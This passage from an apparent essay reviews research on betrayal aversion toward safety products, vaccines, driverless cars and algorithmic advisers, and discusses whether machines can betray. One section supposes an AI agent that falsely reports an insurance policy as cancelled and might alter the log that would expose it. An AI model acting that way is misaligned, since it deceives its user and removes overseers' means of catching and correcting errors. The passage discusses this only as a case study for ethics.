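Other products gave similar results. The Skeptical OB's *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* (2011) quotes a version about two flats with different smoke alarms. Tenants with Alarm One had a 2% chance of dying in a night-time fire. Alarm Two cut this to 1%, but its wiring sometimes started fires, which added a 0.01% chance of death. Most people chose the flat with Alarm One. Dwibedi's *The Interactive Effect of Policies and Preferences on Decision Making* (2022) notes that in the 2003 paper the difference between the betrayal and non-betrayal versions was statistically significant for airbags and smoke alarms but only marginally so for vaccines.

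The numbers imply an extraordinary dislike of airbag deaths. Suppose that an ordinary death in a crash counts as 1 and a death caused by the airbag counts as w. The first car is the better choice only if

2 < 1 + 0.01w

so w must be more than 100. In other words, the tolerance ratio for ordinary crash risk relative to airbag risk is above 100. The ratio for chance relative to a person was about 1.5 in the original American trust game, and it was lower in most later experiments.

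A ratio of 1.5 is far too small to produce the airbag choice. It would raise the second car's weighted risk only from 1.01% to 1.015%, and a buyer with that ratio would keep choosing the second car until the airbag's own risk reached 0.67%, 67 times the figure in the experiment. A ratio of 100 would fit the trust game just as poorly. A player who would bet on the urn at 32% would want a 99.3% chance of honesty before trusting a stranger, whereas the American average was 54%. Even the 45% of Aimone and colleagues' participants who wanted better odds from a person than from chance had a ratio of only 1.7, which is probably an overestimate because it covers only the people whose answers showed a gap.

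Higher stakes do not explain the difference, because they should either leave the ratio at 1.5 or bring it closer to 1. A manufacturer invites more trust than a stranger in a laboratory, so the betrayal may be worse. But to explain the difference, the weight given to betrayal would have to rise from about 0.5 to 99, and the person who bears most of the harm is dead and cannot feel betrayed.

A betrayal aversion of fixed strength can therefore hardly explain both results. The airbag choice looks more like following a rule, such as "never buy a safety device that can kill you", than making a trade-off. Someone who follows that rule would reject the second car whether its airbag risk was 0.01% or 0.0001%. At the lower risk, w would have to exceed 10,000, so the figure of 100 does not measure anything for that person. In *Moral heuristics*, Sunstein (2005) regards moral rules of thumb as shortcuts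 that can lead to absurd judgments. In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) reply that this rule may be sensible.

### What weakens the effect

Koehler and Gershoff think the possibility of a safety device killing its owner is upsetting enough to keep people from comparing the risks. In their 2011 paper, they reported five studies, each of which found a condition that made people more likely to choose the safer option.

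The first study changed the betrayal from an action to an omission, so the product did harm by failing to act. The second paired the choice with pleasant imagery, and the third presented the risks visually. In the fourth, people chose for somebody else. In the fifth, people who thought more intuitively showed less of the effect.

The third result is the strongest evidence against a fixed weight. A picture of the risks contains no new information, so a buyer who counted one airbag death as more than a hundred others would still choose the first car after seeing it. If the picture changes her mind, her original choice depended partly on how she took in the numbers. The fourth result fits an emotional explanation, since a death is less frightening when it would be someone else's. It also suggests that an official who sets safety rules for the public may be less averse to betrayal than the people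 exposed to the product's risks.

The fifth result is odd because, if strong feelings cause people to choose the more dangerous car, those who rely on intuition should choose it more often, not less. Perhaps intuitive thinkers notice that 1% is half of 2%, while careful thinkers dwell on the airbag. This explanation is a guess, but a later experiment on vaccines produced a similar result.

### The vaccine experiments

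Alsharawy, Dwibedi and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion*, surveyed 888 Americans in March 2021, early in the Covid vaccination campaign. Over a third were betrayal averse. The risk of betrayal reduced vaccine acceptance by 8% to 26%, depending on the source of the risk, and the reduction was greatest when the survey attributed the risk to scientists or the government.

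Dwibedi repeated the experiment that September with 597 people. They read about a new disease that killed 2% of the unvaccinated. A free vaccine pill reduced the risk of death to 1.01%, made up of a 1% risk from the virus and a 0.01% risk from another source. In one version that source was the vaccine's side effects, and in the other it was problems unrelated to the vaccine. Participants rated their willingness to take the vaccine in both versions, on a seven-point scale from "definitely reject" to "definitely accept". The total risk was the same in both, so any difference between the ratings had to come from the source of the 0.01% risk.

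About 29% of participants (roughly 173 people) were less willing to take the vaccine when side effects caused the extra deaths, 8% (roughly 48) were more willing, and 63% gave the same answer both times. Chance would almost never produce a split this uneven between those who changed their answers, and it is far more uneven than the 25 against 18 in Aimone and colleagues' trust game. Protective products seem to provoke betrayal aversion more reliably than strangers do.

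The average effect was modest, though. Among the 102 participants who saw no persuasive message first, willingness fell from 5.21 to 4.68 when side effects were to blame. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average participant still leaned towards taking the vaccine. In Koehler and Gershoff's experiments, by contrast, most people chose the more dangerous product. Someone whose rating drops from 7 to 6 counts as betrayal averse but has not turned the vaccine down. The results replicate the direction of the original effect, but they don't suggest that one death from side effects matters as much as a hundred from disease. Both vaccine studies also come from the same group of researchers, and no participant had to take a vaccine.

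The other participants in Dwibedi's experiment read one of five short messages before answering. The most effective message was to "really focus on using your emotions". The gap between the two versions was 0.14 points among people who read it, compared with 0.53 among those who read nothing. Advice to think objectively and analytically was less effective, with a gap of 0.30 that was only marginally different from the baseline. Explaining betrayal aversion to people and asking them to resist it made no reliable difference. Like the result about intuitive thinkers, these results fit poorly with the theory that emotion causes betrayal aversion.

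The best message narrowed the gap between the two versions, but about a third of that narrowing came from lower willingness to vaccinate in the version where the vaccine was blameless. None of the messages significantly raised willingness in either version.

### Omission, small numbers and suspicion

Omission bias is a tendency to judge harm from doing something more harshly than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. The review *Mapping the Cognitive Biases Related to Vaccination* describes research by Ritov and Baron in which parents were strongly inclined not to vaccinate when the vaccine could have adverse effects. Omission bias could explain the results of the vaccine experiments without any betrayal. The decision to take the pill can cause a side effect but not a death from an unrelated problem, so someone who dislikes causing harm may refuse it.

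Omission bias does not explain the airbag choice so easily. Everyone had to pick one of two cars, and picking the first is as much an action as picking the second. The review attributes omission bias partly to people's expectation that they will feel responsible and regret what they did. On that account, people should be even more reluctant to risk an airbag death when they are choosing for someone else, but Koehler and Gershoff found the reverse. (The someone else was a stranger, according to Newsday. Parents may well feel differently about their own children.)

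A more serious rival explanation is that people have trouble with small probabilities. They tend to act as though small probabilities were larger than they are, and VaccineNation's *Deliberate ignorance predicted vaccine refusal in study* summarizes research on 1,200 Americans that allows for this in decisions about Covid vaccines. A curve that economists commonly use for losses of money turns 0.01% into about 0.17%, 1% into 4.0% and 2% into 6.2%. The second car is still the better choice, at about 4.1% against 6.2%. But to make the first car preferable, an airbag death now has to count as only 13 ordinary deaths, rather than 100. A buyer who makes no distinction between 1% and 0.01% may just notice that there are two ways she could die in the second car and one in the first.

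People also focus on the number of victims and overlook how many people were at risk. *Biases in medical decision-making* (Cantarella, Cantarella and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants thought cancer was more dangerous if it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than if it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. In the paper's own study, 748 people in Britain rated 16 descriptions of vaccines and treatments that varied in how many side effects were reported and how many people had taken the medicine. Participants generally preferred the medicines with lower risks. But when the rates were the same, they reacted more to the number of side effects for vaccines than for treatments.

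That extra sensitivity would be expected if people hold protective products to a higher standard, but it mostly disappeared once Cantarella and colleagues controlled for participants' attitudes to vaccination and anxiety about infection. The comparison between protective products and others is also imperfect, because one of the treatments was a cholesterol medicine, which people take to prevent heart disease.

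Confusion about numbers cannot fully explain the effect, because the 0.01% was the same whether or not the product was responsible for it. The confusion more likely magnifies the effect. People dislike the second car because of what causes the death, and their poor grasp of 0.01% keeps them from noticing how small that risk is.

People may also disbelieve the stated odds. To prefer the first car purely for safety, a buyer would have to think the airbag's own risk was over 1%, a hundred times the stated figure. That would take a lot of suspicion, but she could instead doubt how well the product protects her. A smoke alarm that starts fires is badly made, so a sensible tenant may doubt that it detects smoke well. If she thinks Alarm Two leaves her ordinary risk at 2% rather than 1%, she can choose Alarm One as the safer option without being averse to betrayal. Attributing the extra risk to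 another cause does not test this explanation, because it removes the evidence of bad workmanship along with the betrayal.

Suspicion affects real decisions about vaccines. *Examining psychological correlates of vaccine hesitancy* notes that people may avoid vaccination when they find the information about it unreliable or inadequate. Suspicion might also explain why blaming scientists or the government reduced acceptance the most in Alsharawy and colleagues' survey. People who never trusted the government have good reason to doubt its figures, even though it cannot betray them.

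Two of Dwibedi's findings count against the explanation that general distrust of vaccines caused the gap between the two versions. If it did, more distrustful people should have shown a larger gap. But Republicans were less willing than Democrats to take the vaccine and not significantly more betrayal averse, and scores on a standard vaccine hesitancy questionnaire did not predict betrayal aversion. However, the most distrustful people may have rejected the vaccine in both versions, which would leave no gap to measure.

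### Which crashes of a driverless car are betrayals

A driverless car sold as safer than a human driver is, at least in part, a protective product. Some of its crashes are easy to classify. If the car brakes hard for a shadow on a motorway and a lorry runs into the back of it, the car has created the danger, and the crash is a safety-product betrayal. If a drunk driver jumps a red light and the car does not get out of the way in time, it has failed to protect its passenger.

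A driverless car that does not detect a stationary lorry and drives into it is harder to classify. Its failure to detect the lorry caused the crash, because the car was steering itself and could have stopped. The failure sounds like an omission, similar to an airbag's failure to deploy, but an airbag does not control the vehicle.

In Koehler and Gershoff's example, an airbag kills someone who would otherwise have survived. A useful test for an autonomous car is likewise whether a competent human driver would have stopped in time. If so, the car has caused a death that its buyer expected it to prevent, but if the human would have hit the lorry too, the car has only failed to do better than a human. To apply this test, investigators must judge what a hypothetical driver would have done, and in many crashes they will disagree.

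How people classify these crashes could decide whether they want the cars at all. Suppose that human drivers would cause 100 deaths on a set of roads. Driverless cars prevent 80 of these, fail to prevent the other 20 and cause 5 new ones, so 25 people die instead of 100. If only the new deaths count as betrayals, and each has a weight of w, people should prefer the driverless cars as long as

20 + 5w < 100

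which means that w is below 16. If people regard every death in a driverless car as a betrayal, the condition is 25w < 100, and w has to be below 4.

The driverless cars are the better choice under either classification at the trust game's ratio of 1.5, and the worse choice under either at a ratio of 100. At 100, even a fleet that prevented 99 of the 100 deaths and caused one new one would be worse, because the remaining death would count as 1 and the new one as 100, for a total of 101. At a ratio such as 10, the answer depends on which deaths people count as betrayals.

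The same crash can also be a betrayal for one victim and not for another. The passenger chose the car because she believed it was safe, while the pedestrian it hits may never have heard of the company. Even if the sense of betrayal depends on a promise of safety, a company may not be able to reduce it by advertising comfort and saying little about safety. People know what an airbag is for without seeing an advertisement, and they are likely to assume that a driverless car is supposed to avoid crashes.

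## Whether a machine can betray

In 1986, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance. People rely on a shelf or an alarm clock, but they trust a friend to keep a secret, and trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". On this view, a driverless taxi that kills its passenger has failed her but has not betrayed her. Yet most people in Koehler and Gershoff's experiments accepted a much higher risk of death to avoid a tiny risk from an airbag. Either Baier's distinction is wrong about machines, or those people were reacting to something other than the airbag, such as the company that made it.

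### What trust adds to reliance

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. Baier thought it was goodwill. On this view, we count on a friend to act out of care for us, so the friend betrays us by acting selfishly. Critics reply that people trust strangers without assuming the strangers care about them, and that a con artist relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley proposed instead that to trust someone is to rely on them to do what they have committed to doing. Her account fits companies better than Baier's does, since companies constantly make commitments but have no feelings.

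*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues for a stricter definition, under which betrayal requires a commitment to be loyal and most broken trust does not qualify. A climber whose partner drops the rope will not feel betrayed as he falls. A journal editor has reason to be annoyed when an author misses a deadline, but may well feel betrayed if the author finishes the article and sends it to a rival journal.

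Other philosophers think that people can trust objects. In *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, Tallant argues that people really trust ladders to hold their weight. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes a kind of trust in which a person no longer asks whether something will work, as when a climber relies on a rope. Nguyen wrote in the New Statesman (2021) that when something so familiar fails, it can feel like a betrayal, as a failing memory does, because it had become part of the person. This explains why someone might feel betrayed by a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine did anything wrong.

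Supervision also matters because, beyond some point, the more a person monitors and constrains someone, the less she trusts him. A driver who watches the road while her car steers itself trusts the car less than a sleeping passenger trusts a driverless taxi. If a machine can betray anyone, the same steering fault could therefore betray the passenger but only disappoint the driver.

### The machine, its developer and the authority

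Together, these accounts suggest that a betrayer must have accepted a duty, known that it was failing in it, and had a choice. The climber who drops the rope by accident meets only the first condition. Some experimental evidence supports the knowledge condition. Butler and Miller found that people stopped demanding better odds from partners who did not know the consequences of their choices.

| Possible betrayer | Accepted a duty | Knew it was failing | Had a choice |
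|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag | no | no | no |
| Driverless car | no | no | only between manoeuvres |
| AI agent that deceives its user | it produced words of acceptance | its records may show the failure | it produced a false report instead of a true one |
| Company that overstated its product's safety | yes | yes, if its own data showed the truth | yes |

A driverless car's software may detect a lorry ahead and select a manoeuvre, but nothing in it amounts to having made the passenger a promise. Engineers decided how cautiously the car would drive, and a company told the passenger that this level of caution was safe.

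The AI agent is the hardest case. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel her insurance policy. The agent says it will, fails to find the right form, and reports that the policy is cancelled. A person who did this would meet all three conditions, but those who think betrayal requires a mind can reply that the agent only imitated a betrayal. *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models* (Ryder, 2026) avoids this dispute by defining betrayal without reference to mental states or moral intent. Ryder ranks deceptive behaviour by how deeply it damages people's means of correcting errors. A false report would presumably be worse if the agent had also altered the log that could expose it. The ranking helps to compare failures, but it cannot settle whether the agent has wronged its user, because it leaves out goodwill, which distinguishes betrayal from breakdown in Baier's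 account.

The company that overstated its product's safety is an easier case, if a company can betray anyone. The philosopher Karen Jones thought so. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she held that people can only rely on machinery but can trust firms and government bodies, which have wills in a loose sense. Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups, while Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, defends group trust with an account based on commitments. On the loyalty view, a carmaker that lied about its crash rate might have cheated its customers without betraying them, because few customers expect a carmaker to put them first. A financial adviser who secretly serves himself more clearly betrays his clients.

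The authority that approved the car could also be the betrayer. If officials knew about a fault and approved the car as a favour to the industry, they were disloyal to the public they had a duty to protect. But if the company gave them false data, the company wronged them too. Passengers may care about these distinctions. In the vaccine survey by Alsharawy and colleagues, acceptance fell most when the survey attributed the risk to scientists or the government.

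A person who feels betrayed after a crash may be angry with a company or a regulator, even if she says the car betrayed her. An experiment that includes only a machine cannot detect this.

### Taking advice from an algorithm

*Till Tech Do Us Part* (Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues, 2025) concludes that people avoid human financial advisers who might betray them but show no such aversion to an algorithm. *A Jagged Little Pill* (Kormylo, 2023) gives the details of an earlier version of the study.

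The researchers recruited 275 people online to invest in a risky asset over 40 rounds. In each round, participants either decided how much to invest or left the decision to an adviser. One group's adviser was Brandon, a smartly dressed MBA student whom they met on a video call and whom the experimenter introduced as trained in the task. The other group's adviser was an algorithm, and they saw a graphic of it at work. Both groups received the same advice, because Brandon only submitted what the algorithm had calculated. In a pilot, the algorithm's rule earned 65% more than volunteers did on their own.

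After ten rounds, some participants read that the adviser had different incentives from theirs and would occasionally invest too much on purpose. Others read that the adviser would occasionally make an accidental error, and a control group read neither warning. The table shows how often people used the adviser in the remaining 30 rounds.

| Warning | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 41% |
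| Accidental error | 45% | 49% |
| Deliberate over-investment | 29% | 46% |

The warning about deliberate over-investment cut use of the human adviser by 16 percentage points, or about a third, while the warning about accidents had no effect. Neither warning reduced use of the algorithm. Participants' later ratings of their concern about feeling betrayed, on a five-point scale, fit this pattern. For the human adviser, concern was 2.7 without a warning and 3.6 after the betrayal warning. For the algorithm, it was 3.1 without a warning and 2.8 with one.

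A second experiment with 123 students and a different human adviser gave similar results. The betrayal warning reduced use of the human adviser by 12 points, a borderline statistically significant drop, but did not reduce use of the algorithm.

The evidence that people avoided the human adviser is stronger than the evidence that avoiding the adviser cost them money. In the first experiment, people with a human adviser earned $2.15 less after the betrayal warning, a loss of about a fifth, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. People warned about accidents also earned $1.50 less than the control group, even though they used the adviser just as often, so luck may account for much of the difference. In the second experiment, which gives better evidence that avoiding the adviser was expensive, the loss was $2.13.

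The conclusion that people showed "no betrayal aversion" towards the algorithm is also slightly too strong for the data, since the margin of error includes a drop of about 8 points. In the first ten rounds after the warning, the warning's estimated effect on use of the algorithm was almost exactly zero. This counts against Kormylo's suggestion, based on an apparent dip in use after the warning, that people were averse to betrayal by the algorithm at first and then got over it.

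Beliefs about frequency could explain part of the contrast. Participants learned that over-investment would happen occasionally, but not how often. A participant might reasonably expect a self-interested man to over-invest whenever he could get away with it, and a program to do it at some fixed low rate. She would then avoid Brandon because she expected more bad advice from him, even if she did not mind betrayal itself. Li and colleagues raised a similar objection to the original trust games.

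The experiment also gave the algorithm no owner. Brandon was a person with his own interests, but the algorithm had no use for money, and no company stood to earn a commission when it over-invested. The result suggests that people don't see an ownerless program as a traitor. The experiment didn't test how they would react to a bank that had programmed the algorithm to favour its own funds. Kormylo adds that algorithms might still arouse a fear of betrayal when physical safety is at risk, as it was in the airbag and vaccine studies. This is a good reason not to apply the result directly to driverless cars.

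### Trust games with a machine

*Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025) comes closer to answering the ambiguity objection. Participants played a trust game with either a person or a machine that made each choice with the same probability as people did. The researchers checked that replacing the person with the machine did not change participants' attitudes to ambiguity or their beliefs about how others would behave. Participants still trusted the person less than the machine. Software that classifies facial expressions also detected more anger while they were deciding whether to trust a person.

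The anger appeared before anyone had betrayed the participants, which suggests that they were anticipating betrayal. But a frown might also reflect the effort of judging a stranger, and software could misclassify it as anger. The machine in this game was essentially a random draw with odds set to match human behaviour. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people prefer chance to a person, but it provides little evidence about how they would respond to a machine that pursues its own aims.

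Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018), in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, used a similar machine and found no difference in trust. Investors could send any part of $10 to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the partner decided how much to return. The partner was a person, a robot acting alone, or a robot whose share went to a person who made no decisions. The robots picked their returns at random from those that people had made after receiving the same amount.

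Investors sent $6.01 on average to a person, $6.11 to the robot acting alone, and $6.18 to the robot with a human beneficiary. The best comparison is between the person and the robot with a beneficiary, because a human received the money in both cases and only the decision-maker differed. The margin of error was about a dollar either way, so the study could have missed a modest preference for the robot.

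People's emotions differed more between partners than their investments did. The correlation between losing money and feeling angry was 0.60 with a human partner, 0.28 with the robot acting alone and 0.42 with the robot that had a beneficiary. Anger therefore depended partly on whether a person had made the decision. People who sent little felt guiltier if a person would have benefited, even when a robot made the decisions, but not if the robot acted alone.

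### When people treat machines worse

Several experiments seem to show the opposite, that people would rather deal with other people. In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), 403 people played a trust game with a human or an AI partner. The first player could settle for 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player could then give each of them 70 points, or keep 100 and leave the first player nothing.

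Among second players, 75% shared when a human first player had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had. This is the study's best-known result, but it concerns people's willingness to betray machines, not their fear of being betrayed by one. The first players' choices are the relevant ones for betrayal aversion, and these hardly differed: 74% trusted a person and 78% trusted an AI. First players also expected nearly the same behaviour from both, with 56% predicting that a human partner would share and 55% that an AI would.

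Other games suggest that people exploit AI out of selfishness. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating, 49% cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI. But in a game where failing to cooperate with a cooperative partner would also cost the player money, 86% cooperated with a person and 80% with an AI, which was not a significant difference. People reported guilt about exploiting humans but not AI.

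Distrust of the machine is clearer in a study by Dvorak and colleagues, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*. The study is the published version of the 2024 experiments in which players trusted a human partner more often than an AI. More than 3,000 people played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of a person, who kept the winnings. People were less trusting, less fair and less cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding, but when they were unsure whether it was involved, they behaved as they would with a person.

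Participants expected ChatGPT to be selfish, and that expectation alone could explain this drop in trust, without any aversion to betrayal by a machine. In fact, ChatGPT tended to be cooperative and generous.

| Experiment | What players knew about the machine | Trust in a person | Trust in the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delle Foglie and colleagues | it matched human choices | lower | higher |
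| Schniter and colleagues | it copied real players' returns | $6.01 of $10 | $6.11 to $6.18 |
| Karpus and colleagues | developers were building it to reason like people | 74% | 78% |
| Dvorak and colleagues | it was ChatGPT | 73% | 62% |

People trusted the machine at least as much as a person when they were told that it behaved like one, and less when they had to guess how it would behave. Players' beliefs about the machine's aims explain the difference better than who receives the money. A person kept the winnings in Dvorak's games, but giving Schniter's robot a human beneficiary did not reduce trust. Beliefs about a machine's aims may also change as people get used to AI, so results from 2021 or 2024 may not apply to passengers or users in a few years.

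### Forgiving a partner over many rounds

The trust games above were all single encounters, but most people who use a driverless taxi or an AI agent will do so repeatedly. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, Tan, Li and Wu (2025) had 148 people play 20 rounds with each of six partners, some labelled as human and others as AI. A program controlled all six partners and set each one's chance of returning money at 25%, 50% or 75%.

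Participants trusted AI and human partners equally at first. As play continued, they invested more often in the AI partners and were less likely to stop after a loss. Partners who rarely returned money lost people's trust faster if they were labeled human. In a mathematical model of the choices, bad outcomes also changed people's expectations of an AI less than their expectations of a person.

One explanation is that a loss also feels like an insult when a person causes it, but not when an AI does. But in the model, people also chose more randomly when they played with AI. Some of what looks like forgiveness may have been experimentation or inattention, which would lose people money with a partner that returned it only a quarter of the time.

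### Algorithm aversion

This forgiveness is surprising given algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in 2015. In their experiments, people became less willing to rely on a statistical model after watching it make forecasts, some of them wrong, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. One proposed reason is that people see a human error as a one-off and an algorithm's error as evidence that the whole system is flawed.

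Later research made the effect look less general. Kormylo reviews studies in which people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its output, if it seemed able to learn, or if the task seemed objective. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found that people often relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from other people. More recently, Schaap ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features, and found limited evidence that people avoid algorithms by default. Their choices depended on how much control they kept and what benefits they got. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to rate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written each answer. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

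Antoniou also separates people who avoid algorithms because they think algorithms are less able from people who simply dislike choosing them. Accurate information about performance should change the first group's behaviour but not the second's. Betrayal aversion differs from both because it depends on what a failure means, rather than on how often it happens or whether a machine is involved.

The second advice experiment shows how to distinguish algorithm aversion from betrayal aversion. Algorithm aversion lowers use of the algorithm with or without a warning, while betrayal aversion lowers use of whichever adviser might betray the client. Without a warning, students used the human adviser in 42% of rounds and the algorithm in 31%, a borderline sign of algorithm aversion. After a warning about deliberate over-investment, use of the human adviser fell to 30%, while use of the algorithm was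 38%. Comparing the two advisers only after the warning would have missed the students' initial reluctance to use the algorithm.

A similar experiment on driverless cars could keep the chance of a fatal crash the same for everyone and change only its cause. The cause would be a tyre damaged by debris in one version, an unintentional software error in another, and in a third a setting the company chose to shorten journeys, despite knowing the danger. People with algorithm aversion should mind the software error more than the tyre, while people averse to betrayal by the company should mind the deliberate setting most. If people in the second group mind the software error no more than the tyre, they probably don't regard the car itself as a betrayer.

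Algorithm aversion and Tan's results may be compatible, because they involve different kinds of failure. A wrong forecast suggests that a machine is incompetent, while a partner who keeps the money seems unkind, and people may excuse unkindness in a machine more readily than incompetence. If so, they will judge a driverless car's crashes harshly as errors, even if they don't feel betrayed by the car.

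### Faces, names and promises

Designers often try to overcome algorithm aversion by making machines more human-like. The advice experiments suggest a possible drawback. A robot adviser with a name and a friendly face might attract more clients at first but then lose them, as Brandon did, once they learned that it might not serve their interests.

Those experiments don't show whether a face would have this effect. Earlier studies had found that people apply social rules to computers even when they know computers have no feelings, so the researchers expected some betrayal aversion towards the algorithm. They found none, but participants had met Brandon on a call and saw the algorithm only as a graphic, so the two differed in familiarity as well as in being human. An experiment with an unseen human adviser and an algorithm that had a face and a name could separate the two effects.

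*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) found that the choice of label made almost no difference to how much people blamed the system when things went wrong. The study gave 478 people a text about either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then described cars that helped with route planning, parking and steering. If trust makes betrayal possible, the word "trustworthy" might increase blame, but blame was 3.50 out of 5 with "trustworthy" and 3.52 with "reliable".

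The "trustworthy" label did make the AI seem more benevolent and easier to use. But these were two differences among 13 measures, and if the measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least two such differences about one time in seven. The researchers had also predicted that the label would make the AI seem less benevolent, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

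On the commitment account, a company that guarantees a safe journey takes on a duty that it would not take on by describing the car as reliable. The duty remains the company's even if the car announces the guarantee. A human-like car might still draw some of the passenger's anger away from the company, which would give the company a reason to prefer a human-like design.

Nguyen's account suggests that betrayal requires neither a face nor a promise. A commuter who has taken 200 safe trips and no longer thinks about the car could feel more betrayed by a crash than a nervous first-time passenger would. Tan's participants became relatively more forgiving of AI over repeated rounds, but this is probably weak evidence against Nguyen's account, because even their best partners failed a quarter of the time and participants had little chance to stop questioning them.

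## Blame and punishment after a machine accident

Suppose a driverless taxi swerves around a fallen branch and knocks down a cyclist. The taxi caused the injury, but whether anyone is to blame depends on whether a careful engineer would have prevented it. Someone who blames the company may want it to fix the software but not want it punished. A court might make the company pay for the cyclist's broken leg even if nobody blames the company, because some liability rules don't require fault.

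Causal responsibility, blame, the wish to punish and legal damages therefore do not always go together. Experiments on machine accidents measure different ones, and some combine several in one measure. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a review of research on the public's wish to punish AI, cites an earlier driving study that measured blame partly by asking whether the engineer should be "punished", the company "punished financially" and the car "destroyed". On that measure, a person who wants the car destroyed only because it is dangerous, as she might want a faulty toaster thrown away, counts as blaming it.

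### When a human and a machine share the driving

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to imagine a car that kills a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. The backup was supposed to step in if the main driver made an error. With Tesla's Autopilot, for example, the machine does most of the driving and a human is the backup.

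In some stories the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian, so only the backup made a mistake. Participants put most of the blame on the backup, and it made little difference whether it was a human or a machine. In other stories the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, so both made mistakes. Here participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale that combined blame and causal responsibility.

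The difference seems to come from leniency towards a machine with a human partner. A machine that was the main driver and failed to stop scored 57 if its backup was human and 68 if its backup was another machine, although it behaved identically in both cases. In a second study, a machine driving alone scored 76. In an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they were not excusing the machine for being a worse driver.

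Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with the makers of partly automated cars, and suggest that federal rules should set the safety standards instead. But the gap of 17 points was not stable. It was 11 points in their fourth study and under 3 in their fifth, the largest, with 2,000 participants. Their argument for federal rules is much weaker if the true gap is closer to 3 points.

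### When the automation causes the crash

Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) found the opposite bias. In one experiment, 325 people in China read a news report about a fatal crash of a partly automated car. Half the reports said the human driver had caused the crash, and half said the automated system had. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the average ratings on a ten-point scale.

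| Rating | Human caused the crash | Automation caused the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feeling | 7.04 | 7.81 |
| Blame | 7.42 | 7.92 |
| Causal responsibility | 7.22 | 7.90 |

The difference in blame is real but small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who read about the automation would give the higher blame rating about 58% of the time. Participants who read about the human rated "the driver", while the others rated the automated system and its manufacturer together, and people may blame two parties more than one.

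The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports that Liu and Du's participants also judged the crash caused by the automation to be more severe and less acceptable, and thought the victim should receive more compensation. They made these judgments whether the victim was injured or killed.

Chu and colleagues found the same bias in people who read a newly written crash story. In 2023 they also asked two language models Liu and Du's questions. GPT-4's blame ratings were higher for the automation (9.01 against 8.30), while the older GPT-3.5's showed no difference. The bias is therefore probably common enough in written language for a model to learn it, but a chatbot's ratings are poor evidence of why people have it.

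Other studies compare self-driving cars with human-driven ones. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Blame Game*, gave 206 people 18 short stories about traffic incidents, from near misses to major accidents. In five of the six situations, participants blamed an autonomous system more than a human who had done the same thing. The exception was the situation where the driver had some chance to see the danger coming. People may expect a human to be better at anticipating danger.

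People blame some machines more than humans even when the machines do nothing wrong. Chu and colleagues describe experiments by Hidalgo and others (2021) in which a falling tree, or a person or dog running into the road, set off the crash. American participants judged the machine's actions more harmful than identical actions by a human driver, and held the machine more responsible. Betrayal does not obviously explain this, because something else started the accident and the car made no error. It could still play a part if people expect a driverless car to avoid hazards such as falling trees.

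### Wishing to punish a machine

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 Americans about harm caused by an AI program, a robot or a human in a medical or military setting, either under supervision or acting alone. Each participant read about one of these agents and rated it on a four-point scale, shown here as 0 to 3.

| Rating | AI program or robot | Human |
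|---|---|---|
| Aware of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |
| Responsible | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserves punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |

People wanted to punish the machines a little over half as much as the humans, though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done. They also tended to doubt that punishment would deter the machines or serve as retribution, rating these ideas −0.75 and −0.89 respectively on a scale from −2 to 2. Most opposed letting machines own assets, which machines would need in order to pay a fine.

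Participants who thought punishment would deter a machine wanted more of it, and a significant number wanted none at all. Part of the conflict in the responses is therefore between different people, so it is not clear evidence that people want to punish machines for its own sake. Some participants may also have taken "punish" to mean "reprogram", since they tended to think a machine could learn from its mistakes, but those who believed this most strongly were no keener on punishment than the rest.

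Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which punishing a computer cost people money, unlike giving a rating. People who discovered that the computer had cheated them out of a fair share of some money gave up part of their own reward to reduce the computer's. They later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. They may have been angry about the unfairness rather than about broken trust.

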